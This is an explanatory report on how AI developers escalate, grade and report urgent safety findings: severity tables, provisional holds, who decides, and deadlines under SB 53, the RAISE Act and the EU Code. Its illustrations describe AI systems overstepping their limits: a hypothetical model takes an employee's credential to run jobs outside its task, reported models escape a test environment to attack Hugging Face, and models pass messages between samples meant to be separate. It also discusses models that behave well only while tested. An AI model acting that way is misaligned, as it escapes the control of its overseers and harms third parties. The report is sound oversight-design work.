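# Escalation paths and convening procedures for urgent safety decisions at AI developers

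## From an alarming finding to a decision

Several companies that build the most capable AI models have written rules for what to do when a model turns out to be more dangerous than expected. The core of these rules is an escalation path, the sequence of people and bodies that a finding passes through until it reaches someone who can act on it. Other rules set how those people meet at short notice and how many must take part. Developers that publish any of these rules usually do so in a safety framework, which is a policy for managing severe risks from the developer's most capable models.

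In a hypothetical case, an evaluator, who tests models for dangerous behaviour, is reading logs from an unreleased model at 7.40 on a Friday evening. About 300 of the company's engineers already use the model for long programming tasks. One engineer had told it to work on a single group of machines and to leave access settings alone. According to the log, at 3.10 that afternoon the model ran into a permission error, found another employee's credential in a shared folder and used it to start jobs on machines outside its task. No test had predicted this. The session is still running, along with several dozen others. The evaluator has no power to stop them, the head of the team is on a plane, and the cause could be anything from a dangerous new tendency to a badly configured folder.

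Something close to this has happened. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that the company's pre-release tests had missed, and that the company then paused access. The weekend timing is realistic too. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) says the 2026 attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, lasted a weekend and involved more than 17,000 individual actions.

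### Six steps to an order

Six steps lie between the log entry and an order that stops the model.

| Step | What has to happen | Who usually acts |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Someone, or some automatic monitor, notices the behaviour | Evaluators, monitoring staff, ordinary employees, outside users |
| Triage | A first check establishes whether the report is real and how serious it is | The analyst or engineer on duty |
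| Notify | The news reaches the people whom the procedure names | The duty manager, then the responsible officer |
| Convene | Enough of the right people meet, usually on a call | The responsible officer or head of security, with the advisory group |
| Decide | Someone with authority gives an order | The chief executive or a delegate, sometimes the board |
| Carry out | The order becomes a change in running systems | Infrastructure and product engineers |

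The responsible officer is the named person who must ensure that the company follows its safety framework. At Anthropic, this is the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance with the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). An advisory group reviews evidence and recommends action but does not make the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result.

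*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposed that AI developers borrow the much older escalation chain used in computer security. In its version, an analyst in the security operations centre, a team that typically watches a company's systems around the clock, passes a serious alert to the centre's director. The director takes it to the chief information security officer and may have standing permission to call an emergency meeting. Security teams sort alerts into real incidents, false alarms and "benign positives", meaning real events that someone had approved, such as a planned break-in test. The Friday evening finding could be a benign positive, and somebody has to ring the other teams to rule that out. A developer may well have one chain for security and another for its safety framework. Its procedure then has to specify which one the evaluator should use, because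 a stolen credential looks like a security matter and a disobedient model looks like a matter for the safety framework.

The measure that counts is decision time, from the first sign of a problem to an order that takes effect. In the invented case, the first sign came at 3.10, four and a half hours before any human knew about it. The last step can be much quicker. OpenAI can stop a model's output in research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). That figure excludes the five steps before the instruction, which probably account for most of the delay.

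### Safety frameworks and the planned review

A safety framework consists mostly of if-then rules. The developer sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. A common threshold is the ability to help a person with basic training make a known biological weapon. The developer then tests its models, and if one reaches a threshold, the matching safeguards must be in place before work continues. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine include conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

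These documents began as voluntary promises and have since acquired some legal force. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the state trusts companies to design their own risk practices and gives public bodies the means to check them. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. In California, a developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. The law's force therefore depends heavily on how precisely a developer has worded its own rules.

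If-then rules suit planned reviews. The company knows roughly when it wants to release a model, so it can schedule the tests, write up the results and pass them to its advisers and then to its leadership. This can take weeks, and nobody needs to be reachable at night. The timetables in the frameworks fit this pace. Anthropic now promises a Risk Report, an overall assessment of the dangers from its models, every three to six months. Microsoft re-tests its models at least every six months, and the South Korean company Naver re-tests its models every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold.

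It made sense to begin with planned reviews because, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, engineers prefer designing out a hazard to responding to an accident. They argue for adding an emergency procedure because testing before release will always miss some dangers. Some arise only when a model interacts with other systems or with users who have unexpected aims, and others appear when outsiders find ways to make a released model more capable. A deceptive model might also recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

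At the end of 2025, the frameworks were still stronger on rules for deciding whether a model may proceed than on escalation procedures for incidents. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Ten scored 50% or more on the rules for proceeding, while five (Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and Cohere) scored 10% or less on escalation. Most of the twelve also scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody had yet identified, such as the Friday finding. The scores rest on published text, so a company with a good unpublished emergency plan would score badly, and at least Anthropic has rewritten its framework since. The escalation criterion also mainly covers what the company will do after an incident, so a developer could score well on it without naming the person the evaluator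 should call.

### How much time a finding allows

Developers have the least time to respond, often minutes or hours, when a flaw is in a public product, because outsiders may already be exploiting it. O'Brien and colleagues list partial remedies, such as restricting particular users, how often people may use the model, its features or its permitted uses. They treat complete shutdown as the last resort. In one of their scenarios, a company reintroduces a limit on use for everyone except approved safety-critical customers such as emergency services. Shutdown gets harder as more people come to depend on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, both before many others had built on them. None of these remedies works well once the developer has released a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) for anyone to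 download.

Misbehaviour in internal deployment, the use of a model by the developer's own staff or systems, usually allows some hours to decide, because there are no paying customers to cut off and the company controls every machine involved. But an internal model may have access to source code and credentials that the public cannot reach, and it may run for days with little supervision. The written rules also cover internal models less fully. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models that the company has released and only "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover an internal model when the company determines that it could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. An evaluator with a surprising log may not know whether either condition holds, since the investigation has yet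 to establish that.

Ambiguous evidence during training can often wait for days or even weeks, because nobody is using the model yet and engineers can normally halt a training run and resume it later from a saved copy. The difficulty is interpreting the evidence. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed "preliminary evidence" that a forthcoming model might meet the company's highest threshold for cyberattack ability. A result like that calls for more tests and debate among specialists, and an emergency call would add little. By September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had gone further, arguing that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which would put the burden of justification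 on whoever wants to continue.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the company's safeguards into the same three categories of research, internal deployment and external deployment, but these categories overlap. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes an incident in which models used an internal software repository as a message board between training samples that were supposed to be separate. Such a finding comes from training and may need a response the same day. The Friday finding could also become more urgent if a model already on sale turned out to share the same tendency. Triage should therefore include checking where else the behaviour could occur.

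### Stopping for now and deciding for good

At 7.40 the company only has to decide whether to impose a provisional hold, a temporary and reversible stop or restriction while staff check the evidence. Nobody can say yet whether it should withdraw the model. After the check, the company makes the final decision to continue, restrict, pause or withdraw.

A hold needs less evidence than a permanent withdrawal. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *H* the harm that a hold would then prevent, and *c* the cost of the hold. The hold is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *c/H*. If the possible harm is a hundred times the cost of a lost weekend for 300 engineers, any probability above one in a hundred justifies the hold. Permanent withdrawal costs far more, so it requires a higher probability, and investigators can raise or lower their estimate during the hold. *H* is guesswork, and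 no one should be doing this calculation in the middle of an emergency. It is useful beforehand, when the company decides how little evidence a duty officer needs.

The people who can order a hold should also differ from those who make the final decision. Whoever is awake and close to the evidence should be able to order a hold. O'Brien and colleagues point to the Andon cord at Toyota, which lets any worker on the production line stop it, and to clinical trials. When a volunteer in a vaccine trial fell ill, the investigator reported it to the company, which informed the regulator and an independent safety board. Either the company or the board could pause the trial. Restarting took longer because the board had to investigate and make a recommendation, which regulators could accept or send back with questions. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of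 its trials. The equivalent at an AI company would be to let one duty officer order a hold, then require the advisory group's analysis and the chief executive's signature for the final decision. OpenAI followed that sequence in 2026. It restored limited access to its long-running model only after new tests, and in August it was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs.

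Holds that are easy to impose have drawbacks. If monitors raise too many false alarms, staff stop taking them seriously. In security work, an abrupt stop can also warn an attacker whom the defenders would rather watch for a while. A hold with no end date can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should, or lapse unnoticed because a team wants its tool back, so the power to lift a hold deserves as much care as the power to impose one. The session monitor that OpenAI built after its internal incident pauses a suspicious session, and the user who started it may then let it continue. That is sensible for a false alarm in a single session, but for a finding about the model as a whole it would leave the choice with the person who most wants the work finished.

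### Questions for any procedure

Anyone who has to design or judge such a procedure can put six questions to it, with the Friday evening in mind.

- Who must hear of the finding? The evaluator needs a name or a duty telephone number that somebody answers out of hours. "The appropriate team" is no use at 7.40.
- Who may decide? The text should answer separately for imposing a hold, for lifting it and for the final decision.
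- Who stands in when that person is away? O'Brien and colleagues were already asking in 2023 for a chain of command to cover absent decision-makers. A deputy who may only pass messages on does not fill the gap.
- How many must take part? A quorum is the smallest number of members whose participation makes a body's decision count. If it is high, a holiday weekend can block any decision; if it is one, a single executive under commercial pressure can wave the model through.
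- By when? A severity level, the grade that triage gives a finding, can fix who must know and how soon. Deadlines in business days are a trap here, since for a Friday evening report the count starts on Monday.
- Has anyone tried it? A rehearsal would show whether the duty number works and whether the engineer at the other end has the access to stop every session. Of the twelve developers that Stelling and colleagues assessed, NVIDIA scored highest on escalation, at 75%, and what set it apart was a commitment to regular safety drills.

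## Reporting and grading a finding, and the legal deadlines that follow

At 7.40 on Friday evening, the evaluator has a log that shows a model using somebody else's credential, but has no power to stop the model. The evaluator has to get the log to a colleague who can check it, grade the finding and tell the right people. If the finding is serious enough, the company must also tell a government, sometimes within 24 hours.

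### OpenAI's incident response plan

OpenAI's staff follow an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The company has not published the plan, but its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 summarises it in about a page. OpenAI may learn of a possible incident from automatic monitoring, an employee, a user's support ticket or report form, a regulator, the press, or a review of activity on and off its own services. Staff then use the plan's procedures to decide whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which internal teams to notify. Response teams look for the root cause, scope and impact, and contain the incident if necessary. Longer-term repairs follow the investigation, and the company may hold a retrospective.

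Some of this would help the Friday evaluator. An employee's report is a recognised way to start the process, so nobody has to wait for a monitor to flag a problem. OpenAI also chose definitions for the plan that suit operational decisions and cover more than legally reportable incidents. This breadth is useful because the legal definitions are narrow enough that a model can do something alarming without triggering any duty to report.

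The summary contains no severity levels, no job title for the person who grades a report, no time limit for any step and nothing on who may order a provisional hold. It describes the people to notify only as the "appropriate internal teams". OpenAI disclosed a little more in a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. According to the institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the company's arrangements include escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations across several functions. OpenAI therefore probably has the parts of an escalation procedure, but an outsider cannot tell whether the thresholds are sensible or whether the rota covers time outside office hours. The institute found no information on an incident reporting framework at Google DeepMind.

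OpenAI has a fair reason to keep the exact settings of its monitors private, since an attacker could exploit them. That reason doesn't apply to the number of severity levels or how soon someone must answer a call.

The company also has a separate Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan, so the evaluator would have to choose between a security chain and a safety chain. OpenAI claims round-the-clock incident response in its chapter on security but not in its account of AI safety incidents, so the security team might answer sooner. But a security analyst could reasonably cancel the credential and close the ticket without asking why the model had used it. A single phone number for both plans, with one person responsible for bringing in the other team, would avoid this.

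### Anthropic's compliance framework

Anthropic splits its rules between the Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety framework, and the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and other regulation. It announced the compliance framework shortly before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The announcement lists the framework's subjects as cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. It briefly mentions that the framework also covers how the company responds to safety incidents, but leaves the reporting channels, severity grades and deadlines to the framework itself. Anthropic's later *voluntary commitments* page still names the framework as the compliance document for SB 53.

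An evaluator at Anthropic who knew only the better-known policy might therefore look in the wrong place on Friday evening. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has chapters on recommendations for the industry, a safety roadmap, Risk Reports and governance, but no separate chapter on incidents.

The split also has legal consequences. At Anthropic, California's penalties for breaking a published framework apply to the compliance framework, so a promise about incident response carries more legal weight there than in the voluntary policy. OpenAI's binding text commits its staff to handle incidents "as appropriate" under a plan the public cannot read. The state's Attorney General could presumably demand the plan in a lawsuit, but nobody outside the company could tell beforehand that OpenAI had departed from it.

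### Reporting a breach and reporting a hazard

Anthropic also has a channel for staff to report that the company has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company revised its noncompliance policy, which covers these reports, internally in February 2026 and published the revision in March, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). The revision added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The policy also protects staff who make reports from retaliation.

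This is useful, but it doesn't suit the Friday finding. A breach report concerns the company's conduct, while a hazard report concerns what a model is doing, and either problem can occur without the other. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had fallen short of its policy several times, including once when it finished a round of tests three days late. The company judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk, which seems plausible for a three-day delay. Conversely, the model with the stolen credential may be dangerous even though everyone at the company has followed every rule. Anthropic acknowledged this in version 3.1 of the policy by clarifying that it may pause development even when the policy does not require it to.

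The two kinds of report also need different handling. Someone who accuses a manager of breaking the rules may need anonymity and an investigator who does not answer to that manager. A report about a problem with a running model has to reach the person who can stop it, and anonymity gets in the way because the engineer who receives the report has to call back and ask which sessions are affected.

The reporting channel that California law requires works at the slower pace. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires large developers to let certain employees report serious dangers or violations anonymously. The company must update the employee monthly and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. This right covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes the evaluator,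 but perhaps not the engineer whose session went wrong. Other employees still have California's general whistleblower protections.

In an emergency, the slow channel is the fallback when the fast one fails. If the duty officer hears about the credential and does nothing, the evaluator can report that inaction, which may itself breach the company's framework. Whoever receives breach reports should therefore have the duty officer's number and instructions to call it immediately when a report describes an ongoing danger.

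### How reports stall

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million after its staff overlooked a warning. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight trading servers. On the morning of 1 August 2012, before the stock market opened at 9.30, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that identified an error in the trading system. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they came in. Over the 45 minutes after the market opened, the firm's system sent millions of unintended orders.

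The emails went to a group, so no particular person had to answer them. Assigning an owner might not have saved the firm, since the messages were cryptic, but without one it was very unlikely that anyone would ask what they meant. A monitor at an AI developer that posts its alerts in a shared chat channel has the same weakness. Each alert needs one named recipient, and it should pass automatically to someone else if that person does not acknowledge it within a short period.

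Whoever is responsible for alerts can spend many hours checking them when most are false. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 internal sessions a day, of which one is dangerous, and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The recipient gets about 100 false alarms for every real one. At ten minutes each, checking them takes about 17 hours a day, which is too much for one analyst, who will start to skim. In its 2024 plans for stronger safeguards, Anthropic described one way to reduce the load, in which a small model that is cheap to run scans everything and passes only the suspicious cases to a more capable one. If the second model removed nine in ten of the false alarms, the checking would take less than two hours. The second model would also discard some real alarms, and the company would have to measure how many.

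Waiting for certainty also cost Knight money. Once trading had begun, its engineers searched for the cause while the system kept placing orders. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made the problem worse. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for guiding staff through such an emergency. Similarly, an evaluator at an AI developer who wants to be sure before disturbing anyone will spend the evening reading logs while the model keeps running. The rules must therefore allow people to report a suspicion they can't explain.

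Secrecy between teams is harder to fix, because the company has good reasons for it. Anthropic's 2024 security plans included multiple clearance levels and separate compartments for sensitive assets, which make a model harder to steal. They can also prevent an evaluator from learning that another team saw the same behaviour in a related model. The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, describes a similar problem. Its recitals, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, warn that information about the lead-up to an incident is often dispersed, and that some of it may be gone by the time the developer becomes aware of the incident.

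The company could give duty officers clearance for all of its models without opening every compartment to all staff. The report form could also start with a few lines that contain nothing secret, such as the model, the type of behaviour and whether it is continuing, so that any team can check for similar behaviour. Whoever takes the first call should save the logs before doing anything else.

### A severity table with three levels

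The table below is an invented example of what a developer could publish. The last column matters most because it specifies what happens if the deadline passes without a decision.

| Level | What belongs here | Who must hear, and how soon | Default if nobody has decided in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harm is under way, or a model is still acting outside its limits | The duty officer by phone within 15 minutes, the responsible officer within 30 | The engineer on shift stops the affected sessions or feature |
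| 2 | There is credible evidence of a severe risk, and the model is contained | The responsible officer within 4 hours, day or night | Any hold stays in place, and the model gets no new users or permissions |
| 3 | The evidence might point to a severe risk but has a likely innocent explanation | A named reviewer within 24 hours, the advisory group within 5 days | Work continues, but the model may not move on to internal use or release |

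In the first example, a user of a public product posts a prompt that gets the model past its refusals and makes it produce working instructions for growing a pathogen. Anyone can copy the prompt, so this is level 1. The default response is to block that kind of answer for everyone except approved customers, such as vetted laboratories, while the rest of the product keeps running.

The Friday finding is also level 1, because the sessions are still active. The evaluator rings the duty officer at 7.40 and gets no answer. At 7.55 the call passes to a deputy, who does not answer either. At 8.10 the engineer on shift stops the sessions. The severity table gives the engineer this job because a default action cannot depend on people who have failed to answer. With the sessions stopped, the finding drops to level 2, and the responsible officer has until about midnight to hear the details and decide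 what other use of the model can continue. The order to stop came 30 minutes after the evaluator's first call but five hours after the first sign at 3.10. Better monitoring is needed to shorten the delay before anyone looks at the log, because a severity table cannot do so.

Ambiguous evidence from training usually starts at level 3. For example, a test might suggest that an unfinished model has crossed a capability threshold for cyberattacks, but the evaluator suspects a scoring error. A reviewer examines the result within a day and reruns the test while training continues. If the second result matches the first, the finding moves to level 2. The grade should depend on what the model is doing, whatever its stage of development, so a model that breaks out of its training environment goes straight to level 1.

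Companies need a rule for doubtful grades, and a workable one is to assign the highest level that the evidence reasonably supports, let any one person raise the grade, and require two people to lower it. Cautious staff may then grade too many findings at level 1, so the company should count false alarms at each level and tighten the criteria if there are too many, without penalising the people who raised them. A fairly high false alarm rate is tolerable when the default response only stops a few dozen internal sessions, but much less so when it stops a product that hospitals use.

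All the limits in the table keep running through weekends. The numbers are guesses, and a company would have to find out in practice whether its staff could meet them.

### When the legal deadlines start

SB 53 is in force, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The deadlines below come from the text of SB 53, the amended New York statute in the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), and the EU Code.

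| Rule | Deadline | What starts the clock | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to believe so reasonably | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
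| SB 53 and RAISE Act | 24 hours | The developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| EU Code, critical infrastructure | 2 days | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement in a serious and irreversible disruption | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| EU Code, cybersecurity | 5 days | The same awareness, for a serious breach such as a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | The same |
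| EU Code, death | 10 days | The same awareness, for a person's death | The same |
| EU Code, other serious harm | 15 days | The same awareness, for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | The same |

Illinois will also have a 72-hour deadline. The 72 hours start when a developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law, Becoming First State to Mandate Independent Third-Party*, 2026). The Illinois law also takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

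Each of these deadlines depends on what the developer knows, so the difference between discovery and reasonable belief matters. In California, a company could argue that it discovered nothing until its investigation was complete, which gives it a reason to investigate slowly. New York's wording removes most of that incentive. If the Friday log were enough for a reasonable belief, the 72 hours might run from 7.40 that evening to 7.40 on Monday evening, before some of the managers concerned had heard about it. Lawyers could dispute whether the evaluator's knowledge counts as the company's, but a sensible company would assume it does and record the time of the first call.

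OpenAI's published sequence is hard to fit into a 72-hour deadline, because the company describes gathering material for the authorities from its investigation and repair work. To meet the deadline, somebody has to draft the report while the investigation is still going on. California and New York allow for this by letting developers amend a report. Under the EU Code, the first report covers the basic facts, including the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response, and the company can note what it does not yet know. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The European Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, as MLex (2025) reported.

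The Friday finding might trigger none of the American deadlines. SB 53 and the RAISE Act share a definition of a critical safety incident that mostly requires actual harm. It covers death or bodily injury from a loss of control or from tampering with a model's weights, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the acts define by reference to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The one exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. Even then, the behaviour must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it. A model that breaks a rule by picking up a credential from a shared folder has not clearly deceived its developer.

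The EU Code covers more events of this kind. It includes serious cybersecurity breaches even if no one is hurt, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the breach is enough. The attack on Hugging Face would easily qualify, and a developer that had signed the Code would have five days to report it. Under the American definitions, the attack would count only if it met the conditions on deception. The Friday finding is less clear, because whether it is a serious breach depends on what the model reached with the credential. The investigation would have to establish that by Wednesday evening.

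These deadlines are a useful outer limit, but they cover only when a company must report an incident to a government. Because they don't set a time by which the company must stop the incident, it could meet every one of them and still let the model run all weekend.

### What the laws require inside the company

SB 53 leaves the internal procedure largely to the developer. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, its internal governance, and the risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The act sets no severity levels or internal time limits and does not require a developer to have anyone on call.

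The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists nearly the same subjects, but it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each of them. If the new state office reads those words strictly, a one-page summary like OpenAI's may not be detailed enough. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A large developer must also give the office the names and details of a primary contact and two substitutes. These contacts exist to answer the government's questions, and the Friday evaluator, who needs a similar list, has no legal right to one. Unlike California's law, the act does not create an internal channel for staff reports.

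The EU Code covers how a company runs in the most detail. Developers that sign it commit to assigning responsibility for severe risks within the organisation, and to giving those responsible enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. Access to information matters when teams keep their work secret from each other, because a duty officer who isn't cleared to see the model cannot grade the finding. The Code also lists signs of a healthy risk culture, including internal reporting channels that staff use, and anonymous surveys showing that staff know the channels and feel comfortable raising concerns. A company could run such a survey in an afternoon, and would probably learn more about its reporting procedure from the results than from the written plan. The Code presents these signs only as examples, so a signatory can choose other evidence.

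### OpenAI's call to extend SB 53

Because the American deadlines depend on what a developer knows, a company that does not monitor a model in training may never trigger them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to close part of this gap by requiring monitoring of new models during training and evaluation. The company also wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity throughout development. The request came a month after the attack on Hugging Face, in which the models had first escaped from a test environment. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before.

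OpenAI's motives may be mixed. Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, which sells systems for controlling AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new duties would raise costs for smaller developers and could protect OpenAI from competition, but that the protections might still be necessary. OpenAI made a similar point about costs in 2025, when it was arguing for fewer state rules. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the effect on small companies would depend on whether an amendment kept that limit.

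For the evaluator, the proposal's main weakness is its definition of a serious incident. As quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the monitoring would cover conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that third party. This definition fits the attack on Hugging Face well, but it would not cover a model that takes an employee's credential and starts jobs on its own developer's machines.

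## The responsible officer and the chief executive

After the engineer on shift stops the model's sessions at 8.10 on Friday evening, somebody must decide whether the 300 engineers may use the model over the weekend, and later whether to restore access permanently. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish frameworks that assign the final decision, though Google's is vague about who makes it. None of the frameworks names a person who may order a provisional hold in the meantime.

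### Who has the final word

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that follow. Before they decide, Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the two officers receive both the draft and the criticism. They need approval from the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers are already creating.

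Williams and Freund note that the officer's post dates from the first version of the policy in 2023. The officer now also checks major contracts against the policy, makes sure the work has enough resources, receives reports of breaches and rules on what the policy means. This last power could save time on a Friday night. If nobody is sure whether the policy covers a model that uses a credential that isn't its own, the officer can settle the question in one phone call.

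At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the final decisions on whether to accept the remaining risk and whether to deploy. Version 2 of the company's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, calls this person "OpenAI Leadership" and allows them to decide without waiting for the advisory group. The nearest thing to a responsible officer is an unnamed "safety organization leader", who helps the advisory group oversee the framework. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson who identified Saachi Jain as head of safety, with the research leads for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reporting to her. OpenAI had not previously named the executive in charge of that work.

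OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework makes two legal entities responsible for compliance, OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the European Union, and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more detail. That may satisfy a regulator, but it still doesn't give the evaluator a person to call at midnight.

These arrangements may change soon. OpenAI promised in August to revise the Preparedness Framework, and by late September it was also working on a separate framework for safety documentation during training. When OpenAI (2026) published the governance framework in May, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still relied on the April 2025 text.

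Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) does not name a responsible officer. It requires "the appropriate governance function" to find the remaining risk acceptable before the company releases a model that has reached one of its capability thresholds. The same applies to high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research. The governance chapter is a single paragraph that mentions escalation procedures without describing them. Google may well keep a list of names internally, but an outsider can't tell whether the governance function is one executive who can be reached immediately or a committee that meets once a month.

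| Developer and framework | Responsible officer | Final decision-maker | Named deputy | Who may order a provisional hold | Time limit for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together | None | Nobody specified | None |
| OpenAI, version 2 | An unnamed "safety organization leader" | Chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | None | Nobody specified in the framework; separate monitoring rules cover some alerts | None in the framework; 30 minutes for those alerts |
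| Google, version 3.1 | None named | "The appropriate governance function" | None | Nobody specified | None |

### What Anthropic's deadlines cover

The deadlines in Anthropic's policy concern publication. If Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that determination. The policy sets no limit on how long the determination may take. An evaluator could hand over the Friday log, wait six weeks for a conclusion and another 30 days for the analysis, and the company would have met its deadline. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to stop the model during that time.

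Anthropic also expects to make some decisions about internal models between Risk Reports. The next report must explain how the company made them and whether they still look reasonable in light of new information. An executive who knows that colleagues will reread a decision has a reason to write down the grounds for it, but the review may come months later.

An earlier version of the policy came slightly closer to an emergency rule. Anthropic promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if a model needed stronger safeguards that the company could not put in place immediately. Version 3.4 has no equivalent, but this matters little for the Friday evaluator, because the old promise covered a known shortage of safeguards and left open who had to act.

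None of this prevents Anthropic from moving fast. The company can still stop training or deploying a model whenever it sees fit, and it covers incident response in its separate compliance framework. The weakness is that the policy gives the power to stop to the company as a whole and doesn't specify whether a duty officer may use it.

### Who may order a hold

The monitoring rules that OpenAI announced in August 2026 come closest to a published power to order a hold. If the monitoring system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They don't have to prove that the model is dangerous or reach the chief executive first. This is probably the best such rule that any of the three companies has published,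 because it settles what staff should do when they are still unsure.

Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, the page goes to three teams, but OpenAI has not explained which one acts if another objects, or who may restart the work. The rule covers all tool use by Astra, its more powerful model. For other models at least as capable as one called Sol, it covers only training and evaluation runs in which the model uses tools. The Friday finding came from a person reading logs of ordinary internal use. At OpenAI, the rule would have applied only if the model had been Astra and the monitor had caught the behaviour first. In the same announcement, OpenAI described several larger pauses from that summer but did not identify who had ordered them.

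OpenAI has been more thorough about the technical systems. *Control Room* describes the system behind OpenAI's 35-second stop. Engineers built it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models' output if Control Room itself goes down. The severity table's defaults apply the same principle when people fail to answer.

A developer writing its own rule could reserve more disruptive actions for more senior people. The engineer on shift could stop individual sessions, and the duty officer could suspend an internal model for everyone. The responsible officer could also halt a training run or restrict a feature of a public product. Only a complete shutdown of a public product would need the chief executive or a deputy. Each of them should be able to act alone, and should know this before an emergency.

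### One person or two

The case for a single decision-maker is speed and clear responsibility. If OpenAI's chief executive alone accepts a risk, there is no colleague to blame afterwards. But a chief executive with a launch date and investors to answer to may want to believe that the model is fine, and requiring a second signature from someone whose job is safety makes it harder to approve the model for that reason.

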